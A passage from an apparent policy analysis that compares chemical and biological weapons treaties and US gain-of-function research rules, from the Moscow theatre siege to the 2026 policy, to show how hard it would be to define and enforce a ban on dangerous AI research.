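During the Vietnam War, American troops used tear gas to force enemy soldiers out of tunnels and bunkers. The United States argued that the 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on using poisonous gases in war didn't cover tear gas. The United Nations General Assembly rejected this reading in 1969 by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions (Bernauer 1990, *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*). The 1993 convention settled the matter by forbidding the use of riot control agents such as tear gas "as a method of warfare", while still allowing police to use them on crowds.

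The Chemical Weapons Convention left stronger drugs in a grey area. In October 2002 Chechen gunmen seized a Moscow theatre with more than 800 people inside. After three days Russian forces pumped an aerosolised drug into the building and stormed it. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the drug. Russia's health minister said that it was based on fentanyl, an opioid painkiller, and that the convention didn't prohibit it. British government scientists later found traces of two related opioids on survivors' clothing and in one survivor's urine.

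Russia based its case on the phrase "law enforcement including domestic riot control". If law enforcement includes riot control, it must be broader than riot control, so police may presumably use some chemicals that are not riot control agents. This is a fair reading of the text, and several governments had reasons to want it, including the United States, where some states execute prisoners by lethal injection.

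Critics could answer that a permitted purpose isn't enough. Chayes, Meselson and Smith argue in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents* that even tear gas is a toxic chemical under Article II, so its type and quantity must also suit the permitted purpose. By the same reasoning, a drug that kills around one in seven of the people police are trying to rescue is hard to defend as a suitable type. It was also debatable whether storming a building held by separatists during the war in Chechnya was police work or combat.

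In December 2021, 19 years after the siege, the members adopted an understanding that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. They had left the question open until then. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, and Russia voted against. The understanding covers only aerosols, and it interprets the convention without amending it, so a government that opposed it can still dispute its legal force.

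An AI ban with an exemption for "safety research" or "national defence" would probably have the same problem. Companies and ministries would describe their projects in those terms, and treaty members might need many years to agree on whether the exemption applied.

### The hidden Soviet programme

The biological convention has no inspectors. Bernauer explains that the American and British governments thought germs were too unpredictable to be of much use on a battlefield, so a country that cheated would gain little. The Soviet Union and its allies opposed inspections on their territory anyway, and leaving inspections out allowed everyone to agree quickly.

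The Soviet Union then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also produced vaccines and other medicines. This helped hide the weapons work, because the same fermenters can grow bacteria for vaccines or weapons, and many of the staff had ordinary scientific qualifications.

In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, while the Soviet government blamed infected meat. When Bernauer wrote his guide a decade later, he could only set out the two accounts. Senior scientists from Biopreparat defected in 1989 and 1992 and described the programme. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak, and an American-led team later showed that most of the victims had been in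 a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

The wording of Article I was adequate for this case. Nobody could have justified tonnes of anthrax as a medical supply, and the Soviet government never tried to. It denied that the weapons existed, and other governments had no right to inspect the sites. The programme's purpose became clear only when people who had worked in it described it.

### American biodefence

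In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a small Soviet bomb for spreading germs. A Pentagon team had assembled a germ factory in Nevada from equipment that anyone could buy, and used it to grow harmless relatives of anthrax. The Pentagon's intelligence agency planned to recreate a Russian strain of anthrax that might defeat vaccines.

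The US government called all three projects defensive. It wanted to know how well the Soviet bomb worked, whether terrorists could build a factory unnoticed, and whether American vaccines would protect soldiers against the new strain. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention allows germs for "protective" purposes, and a small sample for testing a vaccine is an obvious example.

The bomb is harder to defend. Critics noted that the exemption for protective purposes appears in the clause about germs but not in the clause about weapons and equipment, so on their reading a country may not build a germ bomb for any reason. The government's supporters could reply that the second clause covers only devices designed "for hostile purposes", and that the CIA had designed this one for a test. Both readings fit the text, but the critics' is safer because a country secretly preparing for germ warfare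 would also need to test its bombs and could give the same explanation.

Other governments had no way to check the American account. In 1994 members of the convention had agreed to negotiate measures to strengthen it (Dando and Whitby, 2025, *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*). The resulting draft would have required countries to declare such work and accept visits. The United States rejected it in July 2001, two months before the newspaper's report, and officials told the *Times* that protecting secret projects like these was a significant reason.

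### Lasers "specifically designed" to blind

A narrower purpose test depends on what the maker designed a weapon to do. A protocol that governments agreed in 1995 prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. It defines blindness as vision worse than 20/200, which means that a person must be within 20 feet of something to see what others can see from 200 feet.

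The test gives engineers much clearer notice than the general purpose criterion does, because they know what they are designing. Their drawings and specifications can also serve as evidence. But the protocol expressly allows lasers that blind people as a side effect, including lasers aimed at optical equipment, which may blind a soldier looking through a gunsight. It also bans only the use and transfer of blinding lasers, so a country may develop them.

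The US Army was then working on a rifle-mounted laser for disabling enemy optics. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, warned that the laser could blind soldiers, and the Pentagon cancelled it shortly before governments agreed on the protocol. The protocol would probably have allowed the laser, given the purpose the army stated.

A ban on AI "specifically designed" to overpower a government would have a similar gap. Developers usually train general models to be good at many tasks, and dangerous abilities can appear as by-products that aren't in any specification.

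### How much inspection helped

Purpose tests worked better where inspectors could check compliance. By 2023 OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, all that member states had declared. The biological convention has no comparable inspection system, and the Soviet biological weapons programme continued for most of two decades while the convention was in force.

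Bernauer's account of allegations about chemical warfare in the 1980s points the same way. When the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, a United Nations team couldn't reach the places concerned, and its reports were inconclusive. Teams that visited the front lines of the war between Iran and Iraq found clear evidence that Iraq had used chemical weapons. (The Security Council was still slow to act on it.)

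Inspections can also miss weapons, though, because inspectors mostly visit what members declare. The OPCW's announcement that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile came in September 2017, less than six months before the Salisbury attack.

### A developer who means no harm

The general purpose criterion suits poisons because their danger depends heavily on the maker's intention. A chemist who makes a gram of sarin to test gas masks needs a safe laboratory but gives the public little reason to worry, while someone who makes it to attack a train is a threat however careful he is. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence worry that a well-meaning company could build a system it can't control. A treaty that copied Article II would allow that system because its purpose would be peaceful. Civilian research on dangerous pathogens raises a milder form of the same problem, since a germ can escape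 from a laboratory that is only developing vaccines.

The part of the criterion about types and quantities might transfer to AI a little better. If a company says it is training a model to forecast the weather but feeds it computer code and millions of private conversations, an inspector could reasonably conclude that the data doesn't fit the stated aim. But a company that says it is building a general assistant can justify almost any data and any amount of computation, because more of both usually makes a better product. A gram of sarin also can't do the harm of a tonne, but quantity matters less for software because anyone with one copy of a model can make a million more.

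This is why the test in the British bill is what the work is designed to do, however good the motives. The test is as broad as the chemical convention's but drops the exemption for peaceful purposes that makes the convention tolerable to industry. Without that exemption, a drafter has to find another way to protect ordinary research.

The small laboratory in the test case would pass the original criterion. Research is one of the peaceful purposes that Article II names, and 5×10²² operations is a modest amount for the project. The staff could answer all of an inspector's questions truthfully, show that they meant no harm, and go on training a model to improve AI on its own.

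## How rules on pathogen experiments define banned research

Most arms treaties restrict weapons or materials usable in making them. Even the Biological Weapons Convention lets scientists make a virus more contagious for peaceful purposes. For more than a decade, the US government has tried to define which experiments of that kind are too dangerous to fund. That task is much closer to defining banned AI research than restricting weapons or materials is.

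Experts disagree about whether rules can single out the dangerous experiments. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who favours stricter controls, told Persuasion that "gain of function" is a general term for any experiment that gives an organism a new ability. He worries about a small category of these experiments, in which a pathogen gets better at spreading or causing disease. Many microbiologists doubt that officials can restrict that category without also stopping related research. For example, scientists often have to grow drug-resistant germs to learn how the resistance works. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports complaints that, even before Covid-19, changing policies had delayed or discouraged lower-risk studies of influenza and coronaviruses.

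### Seven experiments and fifteen agents

In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had accidentally made the mousepox virus far more lethal. They had added a gene in the hope of making mice infertile, but the new virus killed mice that were naturally resistant and about half of the vaccinated ones. A committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, discussed the case in a 2004 report that named seven "experiments of concern". These were experiments that would:

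- make a vaccine ineffective
- give a pathogen resistance to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe dangerous
- make a pathogen more transmissible
- change which species a pathogen infects
- help a pathogen evade detection
- make an agent or toxin usable as a weapon

The Fink committee wanted experts to review such experiments in advance, not to ban them. Its list names results instead of techniques, so somebody has to predict what an experiment will do to decide whether the list covers it. The mousepox team didn't expect the result it got, so it could honestly have said beforehand that its experiment wasn't on the list.

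The government made its first rule of this kind in 2012, after two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the resulting controversy led bird flu researchers to halt their work voluntarily. The 2012 policy applied to research that combined one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins with one of seven effects much like Fink's. A grant officer could tell that most projects fell outside the policy just by checking the name of the organism.

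Reviewers then applied a functional test to the remaining research, asking whether it "can be reasonably anticipated" to provide something that people could directly misapply to cause harm (Federal Register, 2014). The list made the policy easy to use, but it left out the mousepox virus and, more surprisingly, the SARS coronavirus, which had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003.

### The 2014 pause and the 2017 framework

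In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories that summer, the White House paused funding for certain experiments on influenza and the coronaviruses SARS and MERS. The pause combined this short list of viruses with a functional test, which covered work that scientists could reasonably anticipate would make those viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals.

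The pause stopped 21 projects. Over the next three years the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Part of the problem was the word "mammals" in the definition. MERS barely infects ordinary mice, so scientists who want to test a treatment in mice may first adapt the virus to them. The adapted virus is more harmful in a mammal, as the definition requires, but it isn't necessarily more dangerous to people.

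A 2017 framework replaced the pause and fixed that problem by covering only work expected to produce an enhanced pathogen that was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. It had no list of organisms, and it exempted surveillance and vaccine production. In effect, it set a qualitative capability threshold. The review panel examined only three projects in about five years, partly because it saw only what the funding agencies referred to it. Such research may have been rare, but outsiders couldn't rule out that the agencies had missed some projects.

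The framework also didn't say which virus to use for comparison. In 2022 a team at Boston University put the spike protein of the omicron variant onto an early strain of the Covid-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice infected with it, compared with 100% for the early strain and none for omicron, so whether it counted as more lethal depended on which parent it was compared with. Gillum and Vogel (2022) report that the university hadn't told NIH about the experiment because it believed that the government had not directly funded the work and that no gain of function had occurred.

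### One experiment in Wuhan, two answers

A similar argument became a national controversy. From 2014, NIH funded EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Scientists there replaced the spike protein of a bat coronavirus called WIV1 with spikes from related bat viruses, to learn which of those viruses might infect people. They then infected mice that carried the human version of the protein the virus attaches to. Mice given one of the hybrids became sicker than mice given the original WIV1.

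Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute responsible for the grant, told the Senate in May 2021 that NIH "has not ever and does not now fund gain-of-function research" in Wuhan (Zimmer and Gorman 2021). Senator Rand Paul insisted that it had. In 2024 NIH's principal deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, told a House committee that whether NIH had funded such research depended on the definition, and that in the generic sense it had.

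| Definition | Did it cover the Wuhan hybrids? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generic meaning | Yes | The virus gained a new spike and made the mice sicker |
| 2012 policy | No | Bat coronaviruses were not among the 15 agents |
| 2014 pause | No, according to NIH | NIH did not expect the hybrids to be more harmful in mammals |
| 2017 framework | No, according to NIH | Nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected people |

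Fauci and Paul could therefore both describe the experiment accurately and still contradict each other. Fauci was using the regulatory meaning, which is the right one for deciding whether NIH broke its rules. But the regulatory answer depended on what NIH had expected beforehand, and NIH later called the mice's illness an unexpected result. Critics thought that giving a virus new ways into human cells made such a result easy to foresee. (The viruses in the experiment were too distantly related to the Covid-19 virus to have been its source, so this dispute is separate from the one about the origin of the pandemic.)

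NIH had also set a numerical limit. In 2016 it told EcoHealth to stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as much as its parent, but it didn't specify what to measure or when. In the mice's lungs, the amount of viral genetic material at some points far exceeded that limit. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in a 2018 progress report, that genetic material isn't the same as live virus, and that the difference had disappeared by the end of the experiment.

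### What "reasonably anticipated" means

In May 2024 the United States Government combined the earlier rules into one policy with two categories. Category 1 still paired a list of agents with a list of experimental outcomes, but it included many more organisms. According to the University of Utah (2025), research fell into this category if it involved a listed agent, was reasonably anticipated to produce a listed outcome (or actually produced one), and met the criteria of a risk assessment. Category 2 dealt with pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and it covered enhancements whether or not the starting organism was listed.

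The policy counted an outcome as "reasonably anticipated" if experts in the field would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They didn't need to be confident of it, but an outcome that was technically possible and highly unlikely didn't count. Guidance reproduced by Texas Tech University also listed work that was normally outside Category 2, such as developing drugs against common human viruses when any resistant strains were not expected to become a pandemic threat.

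This is a fairly good functional test, but it looks at one project at a time. Suppose each of 200 independent projects has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous virus, and experts regard 1% as highly unlikely. No project meets the definition, yet the chance that at least one of them produces such a virus is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Nobody learned how well the test would work in practice, because the President ordered the policy's replacement the day before it was due to take effect. The planned date was 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

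### The 2025 order and tuberculosis

The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order covers research that could have significant societal consequences and that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes. It took those outcomes almost word for word from the 2012 policy but dropped the list of 15 agents, so they apply to any infectious agent or toxin. Because the order covers outcomes that research achieves as well as those it seeks, it could also cover a result like the one in Wuhan, even if nobody expected it.

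NIH soon suspended more than 40 awards. The Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them and said that NIH had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Officials had classed twelve of the tuberculosis projects under the outcome about conferring resistance to treatment. Most of the suspended tuberculosis projects used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and some aimed to weaken the bacterium.

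The definition was only partly to blame. In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH explained that staff had identified projects that might meet the definition and then "inappropriately" removed those they judged did not meet it. Its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, directed them to submit the full list. NIH was therefore pausing everything that could conceivably be dangerous, although the executive order covered only research that sought or achieved a listed outcome. The staff believed they could tell which projects met the definition, but their superiors didn't want to rely on their judgment.

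### The policy of July 2026

The order had called for a new policy within 120 days. That deadline passed in September 2025 with nothing published, as Reason (2025) complained. The United States Government (2026) issued the policy the following July and described it as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. It has two levels:

| Class | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Seeks, achieves or "has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome | No federal funding |
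| Potentially dangerous | "Could potentially result" in a listed outcome | Funding only after an independent body has reviewed the project |

Both classes also require that the research could have significant negative consequences for society. The wording about substantial risk closes a gap in the 2025 order, which didn't clearly cover experiments that were likely to produce a dangerous result but hadn't yet done so and weren't intended to. The middle class of research gives officials an alternative to banning every doubtful project. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) praises this flexibility because no set of lists could cover everything biologists might do.

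The policy doesn't define "substantial risk". It reuses the 2024 explanation of "reasonably anticipated" to define "has the potential", a phrase that appears in neither test but does appear in the instructions to researchers. They must halt federally funded work if it "has the potential to meet the definition of potential" dangerous research. Read literally, this covers work that only might count as research that might be dangerous. Lipsitch said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive".

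The agencies' guidance might narrow that range. It was due by mid-November, but in late November Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page that tracks new rules, still advised researchers to watch for it. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said in July that flagged projects would stay paused until NIH had its own requirements in place.

### Predicting results in biology and in AI

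The word "seeks" narrows a rule about pathogens because few biologists want to make a germ more dangerous. But nearly every AI developer is trying to make models more capable, so a rule that covered any research seeking or risking greater capability would cover most of the field. Drafters therefore have to name particular dangerous abilities, and those often improve along with harmless ones.

AI developers may also find it harder than virologists to predict their results. A virologist who changes one protein can compare the new virus with its parent and watch a short list of traits, while forecasts based on smaller AI models can miss a specific new skill. A test based on what experts reasonably anticipate would therefore miss some of the surprises that worry supporters of a ban, and small experiments would add up much as the 200 projects do. MIRI's list of restricted research has the same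 weakness wherever it depends on predicting a "significant" gain.

Under one part of the 2026 policy, which requires no forecast, a scientist whose project turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research must halt it immediately and report it within 24 hours. AI developers could follow a similar rule fairly easily, since they can test saved copies of a model during training. But the rule would do little to reassure anyone who thinks the first superintelligence could escape control within a day.

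The policy also separates design from construction. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless the research involves a foreign entity of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government chose to monitor the use of AI in biology instead of refusing to fund it. Officials can treat design separately because a virus designed on a computer can't infect anyone until a laboratory makes it. AI research has no equivalent step, because the code and the trained weights are the product.

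### Laboratories without grants

All these American policies work mainly as conditions on federal money. The 2026 policy requires universities that receive such money to check their privately funded work too, and to report anything dangerous or potentially dangerous once a year. It only "strongly encourages" institutions without federal funds to adopt similar oversight, though refusal may affect later grants and contracts. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would take a new statute. The 2025 order had asked for a strategy on private research, and a legislative proposal to fill any gaps, within 180 days. The policy, issued more than a year after the order, left the matter to a working group.

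This gap would be far larger for AI, because the leading companies pay for their own research. A funding rule would mostly restrict universities, which can't afford the largest training runs. The government could refuse to buy from companies that broke the rule, but a company with enough private customers could do without those sales.

The United States has pathogen rules that bind private laboratories under threat of prison, but they are much narrower than its rules for grant applicants. These rules, the select agent regulations, apply to listed organisms and toxins. They require advance approval for a few kinds of experiment, such as giving a listed germ resistance to a drug when it isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally. Approval is also required for making DNA with the genes for a listed toxin, if less than 100 billionths of a gram of the toxin per kilogram of body weight would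 kill half the animals exposed to it. The regulations therefore rely mostly on lists and include a numerical threshold, while the broadest functional tests apply only to grant applicants.

The small laboratory in the test case spends about $50,000 of its own money on training, so no funding condition would apply to it, however well the government defined dangerous research.
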